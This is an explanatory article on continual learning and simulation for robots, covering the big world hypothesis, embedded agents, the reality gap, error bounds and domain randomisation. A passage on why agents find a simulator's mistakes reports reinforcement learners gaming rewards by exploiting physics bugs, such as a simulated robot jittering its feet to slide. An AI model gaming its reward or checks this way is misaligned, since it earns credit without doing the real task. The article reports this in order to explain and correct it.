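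A robot that learns ten grips and then stops learning will know the grip for only 1% of the parcels it handles over the years, so its success rate is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 50% = 50.5%. A robot that keeps learning replaces an old grip whenever it meets a new product. It guesses on the first parcel of each of the ten products on a truck and knows the grip for the other 290 parcels, so on average it succeeds with 295 of the 300.

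| Robot | Grips it can remember | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learns ten grips, then stops | 10 | 50.5% |
| Learns 100 grips, then stops | 100 | 55% |
| Keeps replacing old grips | 10 | 98.3% |
| Learns every grip, then stops | 1,000 | 100% |

To match the robot that keeps learning, one that stops would need room for 967 grips.

The products in this example don't change. The world seems to change only because the robot has too little memory to hold all of it. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an environment non-stationary for a particular agent if new observations never stop providing information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. The depot is non-stationary for a robot that remembers ten grips, but it stops being non-stationary for one that remembers 1,000 once that robot has seen every product.

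Sutton and Silver had made a similar point in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), which they wrote with Koop years before founding separate companies. The paper compared algorithms that settle on one solution with algorithms that "track", which keep adjusting to recent experience. In a simple artificial problem that never changed, tracking could do better than any algorithm that settled. They found the same advantage in computer Go. A single game visits only a tiny part of the possible positions, so a program with limited capacity can presumably gain by specialising in the positions at hand. AlphaProof did something comparable when it trained on variations of the Olympiad problem it was stuck on.

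Tracking helps only if the recent past predicts the near future better than the distant past does. If every truck carried a random mixture from all 100 shops, the last ten products would be no more likely to come next than any other ten. The robot that kept learning would also succeed 50.5% of the time, so it would gain nothing by continuing to learn. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge such cases, in which all past experience is equally informative about the future. A big world is therefore not enough to make continual learning worthwhile.

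A small agent that keeps learning also has to choose what to discard. Kumar and colleagues measure an agent's error by how much worse its predictions are than those it could make if it remembered everything. They prove that this error is the sum of two parts:

error = forgetting + implasticity

Forgetting is discarding useful information about the future from memory, as when the robot discards the grip for vases while there are still vases on the truck. Implasticity is failing to store useful information from a new observation, as when the robot sees the right grip for a teapot but doesn't store it. The robot loses parcels in both cases. Discarding the vase grip after the last vase does almost no harm, because there is only a 1% chance that the next truck comes from the same shop. Many tests of continual learning nevertheless penalise an agent for forgetting anything.

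When neural networks train on new data, they can lose much of what they knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After long training, they can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one example damages its earlier knowledge, and that companies avoid this by combining data from many users into one large update. A robot with a single stream of experience can't combine data this way.

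Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His first remedy is to have the network learn a separate learning speed for each parameter, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives. His second is an algorithm called continual backprop. In ordinary training, the parameters start out random and gradually become less varied, so continual backprop keeps adding new units with random parameters. Sutton and Javed hope to combine these methods over the next couple of years.

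### Agents outside and inside their environment

In an ordinary simulation, the agent isn't part of the simulated world. The parcel robot's neural network runs on a server alongside the program that computes the virtual depot, and nothing in the depot corresponds to that server. The engineers can double the size of the network without changing the depot. If the environment is a closed world, such as the parcel-sorting puzzle, the agent can even become larger than the environment by storing the score of every possible solution.

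Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents that stand outside their environment in this way "dualistic". Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in all of them, but no computer could run it. AIXI has to be larger and more powerful than anything it reasons about.

An embedded agent is part of its environment. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts it with an agent larger than its environment, which can hold an exact model of that environment and work through the consequences of every possible course of action. If the larger agent is unsure what the environment is like, it can keep every possibility in mind. An embedded agent can't do any of these things in a straightforward way.

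One obstacle is that the environment includes the agent. A complete model of a real parcel depot would have to include the server that runs the agent, down to the memory chips that store the model. That part of the model would need to be as big as the whole agent, which would leave no memory for modeling the parcels.

### A world made of cells

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized this relationship mathematically. Earlier formal work on the big world hypothesis had imposed a limit on the agent, such as a maximum amount of memory. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits are arbitrary, are often hard to measure, and rule out building larger agents, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They wanted a problem that would be too large for an agent of any size, without imposing a limit on the agent.

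They call their solution a universal-local environment. It is universal because it can carry out any computation, given enough time and space. It is local because the same rule applies everywhere, and each point's next state depends only on its current state and those of its neighbours.

An example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. People have used these rules to build patterns that work as a general-purpose computer.

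The further ahead an agent predicts, the more of the world it needs to know. Because the rules are local, predicting one cell one step ahead requires knowing a 3 × 3 block of cells. Predicting it two steps ahead requires a 5 × 5 block, and predicting it 100 steps ahead requires a 201 × 201 block, or 40,401 cells.

The agent in this theory is a finite patch of the grid. Some of its cells receive input x from outside, some produce output y, and the rest hold its internal state θ. At each step the patch computes

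y = π(x; θ) and θ′ = u(x; θ)

where π is the policy and u is the rule that updates the internal state. The Game of Life's ordinary rules carry out both computations, so the agent needs no separate computer. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, if everything that affects the patch's internal state passes through its inputs, the patch is equivalent to an agent with memory in a partially observable Markov decision process. The process has infinitely many possible states, and the agent observes only its input cells.

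The agent is limited because it is finite. An agent with three on-off cells of memory has eight internal states, so if its input stays the same, it must start repeating itself within eight steps. A larger agent can go longer, but it will also repeat itself eventually. The grid around it is infinite and can produce patterns that never repeat, so there are always behaviours that the agent can't produce, however large it is.

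The agent is also limited by its size and speed. Even a simple sensor takes up many cells, so the agent can't observe everything around it at the scale of single cells. It may also need many steps of the grid to complete one of its own, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. A physical computer has much the same limits, since it is made of a great many atoms and can't track every atom in the room.

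Lewandowski and colleagues use the Game of Life to show that environments of this kind exist, not to suggest that anyone should build an agent in it. The example also shows that a simulated world can contain its agent, at least in principle. Their proof depends on the agent being a finite part of an infinite whole, which need not be physical.

### Measuring whether an agent keeps adapting

Lewandowski and colleagues also needed a goal that would make continual learning worthwhile, and they propose one called interactivity. It relies on algorithmic complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent's interactivity is

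I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

where behaviour means the agent's inputs and outputs over a set number of steps. Interactivity is high if the future behaviour is complex but the past makes it much easier to predict.

Suppose the parcel robot makes 1,000 choices between two grips. If it always chooses the same grip, a program of perhaps 20 bits can describe the whole sequence, so its interactivity can't be more than 20 bits. If it tosses a coin each time, the description takes about 1,000 bits, and knowing the earlier tosses doesn't shorten it, so interactivity is about zero. If the choices depend on what the robot has learned about hundreds of products, the description might take 900 bits from scratch but only 300 given the robot's history, so its interactivity would be 600 bits. Interactivity resembles the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues,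 which also combines novelty with learnability, but it doesn't require an outside observer.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity of an agent with capacity C lies between αC and C, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1, apart from constants that don't depend on the agent. The upper limit holds because a finite agent can't produce behaviour more complex than itself. To prove the lower limit, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and part to simulate a smaller agent, and that searches for the most interactive future. So however large a finite agent is, a larger one can do better.

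They also prove that an agent pursuing interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This is less surprising given how they measure interactivity. Algorithmic complexity is generally impossible to compute, so in practice they use prediction errors instead. The agent predicts its own behaviour with two copies of a predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning, and interactivity is the difference between their total squared errors. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 8 and the learning copy's to 3, interactivity is 5. A predictor that has stopped learning is identical to its frozen copy, so its interactivity is zero by definition.

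For the patch in the grid, "stops learning" means that its internal state, including ordinary memory, no longer changes at all. A language model with fixed parameters that remembers the current conversation would still count as learning in this sense, although Sutton's complaint about language models is that their parameters never change.

The researchers then tested which neural networks could sustain interactivity. The agent had no outside world and observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. At every step, the policy planned ten actions ahead and adjusted itself to make the frozen predictor's errors large and the learning predictor's errors small. This objective favors sequences of actions that are unpredictable at first but can be learned as they unfold.

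They compared two kinds of policy network. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds them up, so many layers can't represent anything a single layer couldn't. The other kind also sets negative numbers to zero between layers, a nonlinear step that lets ordinary neural networks represent complicated functions.

The deep linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed waves that kept changing shape, so a predictor had to keep learning to follow them for more than a short time. Widening the network helped slightly. Adding layers helped a great deal but made interactivity fluctuate more. The deep nonlinear network could represent far more, but its interactivity collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues link this failure to loss of plasticity, which linear methods avoid in other experiments.

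The networks had no more than four layers, but the method had to calculate the effect of every adjustment through ten planned steps, so it was in effect training a network 40 layers deep. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The experiment also measured adaptation whether or not it was useful, so a parcel robot could score well by waving its arm in elaborate patterns without touching a parcel. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn useful behaviour of equal or lower complexity, but they haven't tested this.

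### Could a simulator be big enough?

Kumar and colleagues think a computer could reproduce the difficulty of a big world, and they propose two requirements for a "big world simulator". The first is that a larger agent should always do substantially better. If c is the agent's capacity and L(c) is the lowest error it can achieve, then L(c) should shrink in proportion to 1/cᵏ for some positive k. With k = 1, each doubling of capacity halves the error, for example from 0.08 to 0.04 and then to 0.02. Large language models have shown a similar pattern as developers trained them with more computing power. The depot with 1,000 products fails this requirement, because a robot that remembers every grip gains nothing from extra memory.

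The second requirement is that the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. Existing tests of continual learning often force the agent to keep learning by changing the problem abruptly. In Permuted MNIST, for instance, the agent must recognise handwritten digits, and from time to time the test rearranges all the pixels in a new order. Even an agent with unlimited memory could not predict these changes. Kumar and colleagues prefer a world whose rules stay the same and which seems to change only because the agent has limited capacity.

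One example is Rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life in which each cell in a row is either on or off. A cell is off in the next step if it and both its neighbours are in the same state, or if its left neighbour is the only one of the three that is on. Otherwise it is on. With an infinite row, this rule can carry out any computation.

The world in their experiment was a ring of 32 cells. A neural network observed 16 of them and predicted their states up to 16 steps ahead. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so one step ahead, only the two outermost observed cells depend on cells the network can't observe. From eight steps ahead, all 16 observed cells can depend on unobserved ones. Doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error on the longer predictions, which satisfies the first requirement. Some networks stopped learning even though they would have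 done better to continue, and the researchers had to keep pulling the parameters back towards their starting values to prevent this.

A ring of 32 cells is finite, and the researchers restarted it from a new pattern every 100 steps because it would otherwise have fallen into a loop. They note that an agent with unlimited capacity could learn everything about it. But the ring was big relative to the networks they tested, and the big world hypothesis is also about relative size.

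This weakens one argument for the physical world. If the only aim is to make an agent keep learning, researchers can use a small agent in a somewhat larger simulation. This lets them develop and compare algorithms with little computing power, which is why Kumar and colleagues want the simulator. But what an agent learns about Rule 110 is of no use in a depot. An algorithm that worked well in such a simulator would still have to learn about cardboard from experience with it or from an accurate simulation of it. The simulator would also have to grow with the agent. To stay orders of magnitude larger than an agent with a trillion parameters, it would need an enormous amount of computing power, whereas nobody has to compute the physical world.

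### Simple solutions in a large world

Some researchers doubt that the size of the world is such an obstacle, because large models might find simple patterns behind its apparent complexity. Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that as vision and language models grow, their internal representations become more alike, even if the models learned from different data for different purposes. They explain this by proposing that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

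Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. A model that has to perform many tasks has fewer possible solutions than a model that performs one. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one, while smaller models reach different approximations. Finally, neural networks tend to find simple explanations for their data, and this tendency should narrow the possible solutions further as the networks grow. Jeen argues that if the hypothesis is right, a learned simulator that kept producing richer tasks might converge on the process that generates reality. An agent trained in it could then move to the physical world without further practice.

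Models could also become alike because they learned from photographs and text made by people. But even if the convergence reflects reality, it doesn't refute the big world hypothesis. An agent could know all the rules of the Game of Life, which fit into one sentence, and still be unable to predict the distant future, because it can't observe the whole grid and couldn't compute it fast enough if it did. Similarly, all large models may come to agree that boxes that rattle often contain glass, but the parcel robot couldn't work out from this what is in the box it is holding.

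The stronger objection to the big world hypothesis is that many tasks require an agent to capture very little of the world. Jeen tested heating and cooling controllers in detailed simulations of three buildings. Under a fixed rule that compared the temperature with a target, a seminar centre in Denmark emitted 19.74 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year. Under a learning agent that had already practised for ten simulated years, it emitted 19.75 tonnes. The weather was so cold that the best policy was to heat the building for most of the year, which the fixed rule already did. In a building in Athens where the controllers could also adjust the airflow, emissions were 68.09 tonnes under the fixed rule and 45.49 under the practised agent. Both buildings had many rooms, changing weather and dozens of sensor readings, but this complexity gave the agent much to learn only in Athens.

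Lewandowski and colleagues prove that some behaviours are beyond any embedded agent, but those behaviours need not be useful, so the result does not rule out such cases. The proof also assumes an environment with infinitely many states. Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite, and only a finite part of it can affect a depot before the next truck arrives. In a finite world, an embedded agent could in principle become large enough to learn everything that matters for its task, even though it would still be smaller than the world.

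How soon that happens depends on the task. A robot arm that sorts the same 200 test parcels in a fenced cell could probably learn all it needs and then stop learning, except to adjust to wear in its gripper. The depot's other agent, which books vans and negotiates delivery slots, deals with firms that may use agents of their own. If those agents keep learning, its knowledge of them will keep going out of date, and making the depot's agent larger won't help much if the other firms enlarge theirs too.

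## Why do skills learned in simulation fail in the physical world?

Even when engineers simulate a setting as simple as a fenced robot arm with 200 test parcels, a belt and four chutes, they have to simplify how cardboard bends and how motors respond. Some of the details they leave out may affect whether a skill learned in simulation works on the real arm. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the differences between a simulation and the real setting it represents.

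In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and in reality. If the simulated parcels are the wrong shade of brown, there is a reality gap, but it won't affect the performance of a policy that ignores colour. Engineers therefore don't need a perfect simulator, only one whose errors have little effect on what the policy achieves.

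In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that a program that worked well on a simulated robot was almost certain to fail on a real one. Real sensors and motors behave differently, he wrote, and the dynamics of the world are very hard to simulate. He also worried that researchers who seldom tested real robots would work on problems that exist only in simulators. His first warning was too strong, since robots trained entirely in simulation now walk over rough ground, but differences in sensors, motors and dynamics still cause many of the failures.

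### Four ways a simulation can be wrong

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) divides the reality gap into four parts. A simulation can have the wrong dynamics, meaning the rules by which one state leads to the next. It can also produce the wrong sensor readings, leave out situations that the robot will meet, and count something as a success when it would not be one in reality.

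A recent experiment in surgery has examples of all four. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take a retractor from a surgeon's hand. A retractor is the instrument that holds tissue aside during an operation. They started with π0, a robot-control model that had learned largely from real robots, and trained it further on 1,500 simulated demonstrations of the task and no real ones. Two surgeons then chose 50 ways of presenting the instrument at an artificial abdomen. The robot grasped it in 90% of these trials, compared with 94% in simulation. In 78% of the real trials, the tissue also stayed in place when the surgeon let go.

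The researchers removed parts of their design and repeated the test. Some of these removals did little harm in simulation but were disastrous on the real robot.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped in reality | Tissue stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without a smooth approach | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without masking the camera image | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| With half as many grasp positions in training | 82% | 58% | 18% |
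| Without practice at recovering from errors | 80% | 78% | 34% |

**Dynamics.** In the full system, the arm approaches the retractor along a smooth curve. When the researchers replaced the curve with two straight lines and removed a limit on joint speed, the grasp rate fell by 8 percentage points in simulation and 36 in reality. The real arm presumably overshot more after the sharp turn. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most simulators model motors as responding immediately, while real motors lag and their gears have some play. A simulator can also lack a mechanism. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that has practised on freely sliding drawers stalls when it pulls a real drawer with a soft-close damper.

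**Sensor readings.** The full system blacks out everything in the camera image except the retractor. Without this mask, the policy still succeeded in 88% of simulated trials, but only 22% of real ones, because the real background was unfamiliar. *FetchMan* (2026), which trained a humanoid robot to walk to objects and pick them up, found a similar effect when it compared two networks for processing camera images. With the worse network, the robot succeeded 42% of the time in simulation but never completed the whole task in reality. Depth cameras often return no reading from shiny surfaces, so a parcel wrapped in glossy film might appear to the real arm as a hole.

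Skills can fail in the physical world when training leaves out situations the robot meets there. When Wang and colleagues trained the policy on 250 grasp positions instead of 500, its success rate fell much further in reality than in simulation. They also tested the robot on two retractors that had not appeared in training. It grasped the one with a similar flat shaft in 80% of trials and the one with a round handle in 58%.

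A simulation can count a skill as successful even when it would fail at the real task. In the surgical simulation, a grasp succeeded if the retractor dropped by less than 20 millimetres after its release, but a surgeon cares about whether the tissue stays in place. The version without recovery practice grasped the retractor about as often in reality as in simulation, yet it held the tissue in place in only 34% of real trials. There was a sign of this problem in simulation that the success rate didn't show, which was that the tip of the instrument moved about twice as far on average as with the full system.

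A simulator can also turn a success into a failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a robot-control model called LingBot-VA correctly placed a can in a basket. The physics program then wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and pushed the two apart in a single 0.004-second step. The can shot out at 22 metres per second, and the test recorded a failure.

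The researchers traced the fault to a fixed threshold that makes the program's collision detection mishandle very small surfaces. The fault occurred in 40 of the model's 44 failures on five tasks with containers, although it didn't always cause the failure. In new trials with a smaller threshold, the model succeeded 98 times out of 100, compared with 89 before. The fault would matter even more during training, because an agent would lose reward for correct placements and might learn to avoid them.

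### How small errors grow

A simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong about a long task. Suppose an engineer runs the same policy in a real depot and in a simulation of it. The rewards are the same and lie between 0 and 1, but the simulator's predictions of the next state are slightly off. The error e at each step is the total variation distance, the amount of probability the simulator puts on the wrong outcomes. If a box catches on the edge of the chute 4% of the time in the depot and 3% of the time in the simulation, e is 0.01.

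The value of a state s is the discounted sum of the rewards that the policy can expect from there on. Let V(s) be this value in the depot and V̂(s) the value in the simulator. Each is the immediate reward plus γ, the discount factor, times the average value of the next state s′:

V(s) = r(s) + γ·Σ P(s′|s)·V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ·Σ P̂(s′|s)·V̂(s′)

Here P and P̂ are the real and simulated probabilities of each next state. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding and subtracting γ·Σ P̂(s′|s)·V(s′), gives

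V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)]·V(s′) + γ·Σ P̂(s′|s)·[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of a single wrong prediction. At most e of the probability is in the wrong place, and the value of a state is never below 0 or above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The first term therefore can't be larger than γ·e/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the differences in later states. If D is the largest difference in any state, the second term can't be larger than γ·D. So

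D ≤ γ·e/(1 − γ) + γ·D

and moving γ·D to the left-hand side gives

D ≤ γ·e/(1 − γ)²

Theorists call this result the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99, values lie on a scale from 0 to 100. If e is 0.001, the simulator's estimate of the policy's value can be off by up to 9.9. If e is 0.01, the limit is 99, which is almost the whole scale and so tells us almost nothing about the policy's real value. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the effective horizon is about 100 steps, an error can happen at any of those steps, and each error can lose up to 100 points of later reward.

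This calculation overstates the danger somewhat, because it lets the same probability go wrong more than once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct for this and find the exact worst case:

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ·(1 − e))

The limits become 9.0 for e = 0.001 and 49.7 for e = 0.01. Their worst-case example can easily be adapted to the depot. Suppose the robot earns 1 point at every step until its chute jams, and nothing after that. If the chute has a 1% chance of jamming at each step but the simulator leaves out jams, the policy's value is 100 in the simulator and about 50 in reality.

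The loss is smaller in most real tasks. If a worker clears the jam within a minute, the robot loses only a minute of reward. The bound also allows for the same error in every state, although errors in states the robot never reaches do no harm. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the states the policy visits in the simulator, with a constant twice as large. Suppose the error is 0.01 in states with film-wrapped parcels, which make up 1% of the states the policy visits, and zero in all others. The average error is then 0.0001, and the limit falls from 99 to about 2.

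Errors can also grow because of the policy. A robot that learns by imitating demonstrations may make a small mistake that takes it into a state no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²·ε, so a task twice as long can produce four times as many. To teach the robot to recover from such mistakes, *SimRetract* interrupted simulated demonstrations, nudged the arm off course and recorded a new path to the retractor.

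Errors also compound in learned simulators because each prediction becomes the input for the next. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that training a model to predict only one step ahead made it more accurate over one step but made its error after two seconds 2.6 times as large.

### Why agents find a simulator's mistakes

So far the policy has been fixed, but an agent that trains in the simulator chooses its policy by simulated reward, which makes the simulator's errors more dangerous. Lobel and Parr show that the agent's policy can fall short of the best policy for the real environment by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overrate the policy the agent learns and underrate the best one.

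Suppose the parcel robot can choose among 1,001 throws. In the physical world, one works 90% of the time and each of the others works 50% of the time. The simulator scores every throw correctly except one of the bad ones, which it scores at 99%. A randomly chosen throw would almost certainly have an accurate score, but an agent that maximises reward will choose the one throw whose score is wrong. It can do this without understanding that the simulator is wrong, because it simply repeats whatever gets the most reward. The more throws it tries, the more likely it is to find one that the simulator overrates.

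Researchers who evolved simulated creatures saw them exploit simulator errors long before the current wave of robot learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples. Some creatures gained free energy by twitching small parts of their bodies very quickly, because the simulator rounded continuous motion into time steps. Others sank into the ground between two steps, and the simulator pushed them upwards to correct the overlap.

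A similar problem arose more recently with the Open Ant, a four-legged robot that costs about $2,200 in parts. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, including Oak Lab's Khurram Javed, designed it to resemble a simulated robot that reinforcement learning researchers often use (*The Open Ant*, 2026). In early experiments, the simulated robot earned a high reward by rapidly jittering its feet to slide along the floor. The real robot could not move this way. The team changed how the simulator handled contact with the ground, then checked that rapid motor commands no longer made the simulated robot slide.

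Even after these repairs, simulated scores did not reliably show which policy was best. The team trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, and tried ten of them on the real robot. All ten made it walk in the right direction, but the policy with the best simulated score ranked sixth of the ten on the robot. This is a problem for learning as well as testing, because an agent improves by comparing policies and can't do so reliably if the simulator ranks them incorrectly.

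### Measuring the robot and correcting the simulator

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system and copy the results into the simulator, which engineers call system identification. The team measured the stiffness of the Open Ant's joints by pressing one of the robot's legs down on a kitchen scale in small steps and recording the force. They measured friction by placing the robot on a tilted board made of the same material as the floor. The equipment is cheap, but someone has to devise the tests, run them and repeat them when the hardware changes. As it walked, the Open Ant wore holes in its feet and produced a fine dust that gradually changed the friction of the floor.

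Measurements can also be ambiguous. If a robot pushes a box and it moves slowly, the box may be heavy or the table may be rough. The engineers would have to lift the box as well to tell which. Measuring can also correct only the quantities that the simulator already represents. If the simulator models a drawer without its soft-close damper, changing the friction value won't reproduce the damper's effect.

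When engineers can't write down what the simulator is missing, they can train a network to correct it. A method called ASAP runs a policy on a real humanoid robot and records its movements. It trains a network to adjust the actions inside the simulator until the simulated robot moves as the real one did, then continues training the policy there. This takes time on a real robot, and *Physical AI* warns that the correction can fit the recordings for the wrong reason. If it compensates for a badly calibrated sensor, for example, it may fail at a different speed or with a heavier load. To check for this, engineers need separate recordings that they didn't use to fit the simulator.

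Engineers have to know which difference between the simulation and the physical world caused a failure before they choose a remedy. To find errors in the simulated dynamics, they can send the same commands to the real and simulated robots and compare the movements. If the movements match but the real robot reaches for the wrong place, its sensors are the more likely cause.

### Randomising the simulator

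Because any simulator will be wrong in some ways, domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of it, with friction, weight and lighting changing from trial to trial. The agent maximises its average reward over all these versions, so a trick that works only at one exact level of friction adds little to that average. If the variation is wide enough, the policy may handle the real depot as it would another simulated version.

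OpenAI's robot hand made this method famous. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a target position in a human-like hand, while randomly varying properties such as friction, the block's weight and the motors' delay. On the real hand, the policy typically reached 13 targets in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A policy trained without randomisation typically reached none.

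In 2019 OpenAI used the same kind of hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The researchers replaced manually chosen ranges of variation with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with little variation and widens each range as the policy succeeds. A conventional program worked out which face of the cube to turn next, so the policy had to learn only the physical movements. The hand succeeded in six of ten trials on cubes that needed 15 turns, and in two of ten on the hardest cubes, which needed 26. This was a strong result for a policy trained only in simulation, but it required months of large-scale training, equivalent to roughly 13,000 years of experience, and a cube with built-in sensors.

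Randomisation uses computing power and also reduces performance somewhat. If the simulated parcels range from nearly frictionless to sticky, the robot may learn to grip every parcel slowly and hard, which keeps hold of them all but is too slow for the depot and crushes soft boxes. If the ranges are too narrow, they may leave out the real value. Randomisation, like measurement, can't supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks.

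Better-chosen variation can greatly narrow the gap. *DexSim2Real* (2026) used a large pretrained AI model to guide the randomisation and make the images more realistic, and also gave the robot several kinds of sensor. On a stacking task, the success rate fell from 88.5% in simulation to 58.3% in reality with ordinary randomisation, from 85.3% to 65.1% with automatic randomisation, and from 93.1% to 85.7% with the new method. Because the new method changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the randomisation.

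Wang and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with the retractor. They masked the operating room out of the policy's view, so they didn't try to simulate every possible room. This avoids much of the burden of variation, but it only works when engineers know in advance what can safely be masked. A robot that saw only the retractor could not react to a person's arm in its path.

### Adapting after deployment

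A randomised policy has to choose actions that work reasonably well under many conditions, while an adaptive policy estimates the current conditions and adjusts its actions to them. The simulator provides exact values for load and friction during training, so engineers can teach a network to infer their effects from the robot's recent movements. If the real parcel arm then rises more slowly than usual, the network can infer that the parcel is heavy and the policy can apply more force. The network's parameters stay fixed, and only its estimate of the current conditions changes.

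Such a policy needs training under changing conditions, such as a load that shifts halfway through a lift. It also recognises only the kinds of change that occurred in simulation. A worn gear might resemble a heavy load closely enough for the policy to cope, but a broken gripper finger probably would not.

The remaining option is to train on real data too. *Physical AI* describes one comparison in which adding simulated data to real data improved performance on real robots by an average of 38%. In another, on pushing objects across a table, simulated data multiplied the success rate by two to seven when real data were scarce, but the benefit levelled off unless the researchers also collected more real data. Accurate physics mattered more than realistic images in the second study. Real data correct errors that nobody has identified, but collecting them takes robot time and supervision and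 wears the robots down.

### Which skills transfer now

Walking is the clearest success in transferring skills from simulation. According to *Physical AI*, policies trained in simulation now routinely work on real legged robots without further training, provided engineers randomise the simulated dynamics and use learned models of the motors. Aljalbout and colleagues also cite drones that trained in simulation and beat human champions in races.

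Handling objects is harder, because contact, soft materials and camera images all differ between simulation and reality. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five kinds of policy only in simulation and tried each ten times on four tasks with a real arm. The best had an average success rate of 25%. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average of 35% for a policy trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. Results depend heavily on the task, and other recent systems do much better on some tasks.

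| Task on a real robot | Best success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object and placing it | 92% | *DexSim2Real* |
| Grasping a retractor from a surgeon's hand | 90% | Wang and colleagues |
| Stacking objects | 86% | *DexSim2Real* |
| Walking to an object and picking it up | 73% | *FetchMan* |
| Pouring from a scoop into a bowl | 30% | *AffordSim* |
| Hanging a mug on a rack | 10% | *AffordSim* |

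These figures come from different robots and tests, so small differences between them mean little. Results can also vary widely within the same kind of task. The best policies in *AffordSim* placed a banana on a plate only 40% of the time. But the general pattern agrees with the assessment in *Physical AI* that simulation works best when the outcome depends mainly on geometry. To grasp a retractor, the robot has to put its gripper in the right place at the right angle. Wang and colleagues didn't simulate soft tissue, and the robot still kept the tissue in place in most trials. Pouring depends on how the contents flow, and hanging a mug requires precise contact between the handle and the hook, so a simulator has to get more of the physics right.

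When skills do transfer, a larger amount of simulated data can make up for some of its lower quality. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on three tasks that combine walking with handling objects. The robot succeeded in 43.3% of real trials after training on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, 46.7% after 100 real ones, and 66.7% after 800 simulated ones. The advantage of simulation was larger when the researchers changed the robot's starting position, the location of the table or the objects. Policies trained on more varied simulated data then succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for those trained on real data, presumably because a simulated room is much easier to rearrange than a real one.

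Researchers often call such transfer "zero-shot", which usually means that the policy had no further training on the real robot. Engineers may still have used real data by measuring the robot to calibrate the simulator, scanning a real room to build the scenes or running real trials to choose the best version of the policy. They may also have started from a model that had learned from real robots, as Wang and colleagues did. For some tasks, simulated data may be able to replace the data from real robots. In InternData-A1, a model with the same design as π0 learned from 630,000 simulated trajectories instead and matched the original in both simulated and real tests. For tasks that depend on contact, however, simulated data are useful only if the simulator's physics is accurate enough, and engineers need measurements from real objects to get that physics right.

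## What do agents gain by learning on physical machines, and how long does it take?

An agent that practises on the machine it will later use avoids the reality gap, but it can gather experience only in real time. Several recent experiments allow a rough comparison of the benefits and drawbacks.

### A robot that plays Atari

Games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, are a standard test in reinforcement learning because a computer can run them quickly and keep score. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays the same games with a real joystick. The team, which included Sutton, built the robot at Keen before Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab.

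A small computer runs the game and shows it on a five-inch screen at 60 frames a second. A camera films the screen, a desktop computer chooses an action from the picture, and three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button. The agent also gets its reward through the camera, from patterns beside the game that change when the agent gains or loses a point. The robot's parts cost about $400, and the whole system costs less than $1,000. A home 3D printer can make the custom pieces in about 12 hours.

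The robot's screws came loose, its plastic gears wore out and a plastic connector broke. Its jerky movements also wore out the joystick, which people can use for long periods without trouble. The team switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly cuts power to any motor that draws too much current. After these changes, the robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

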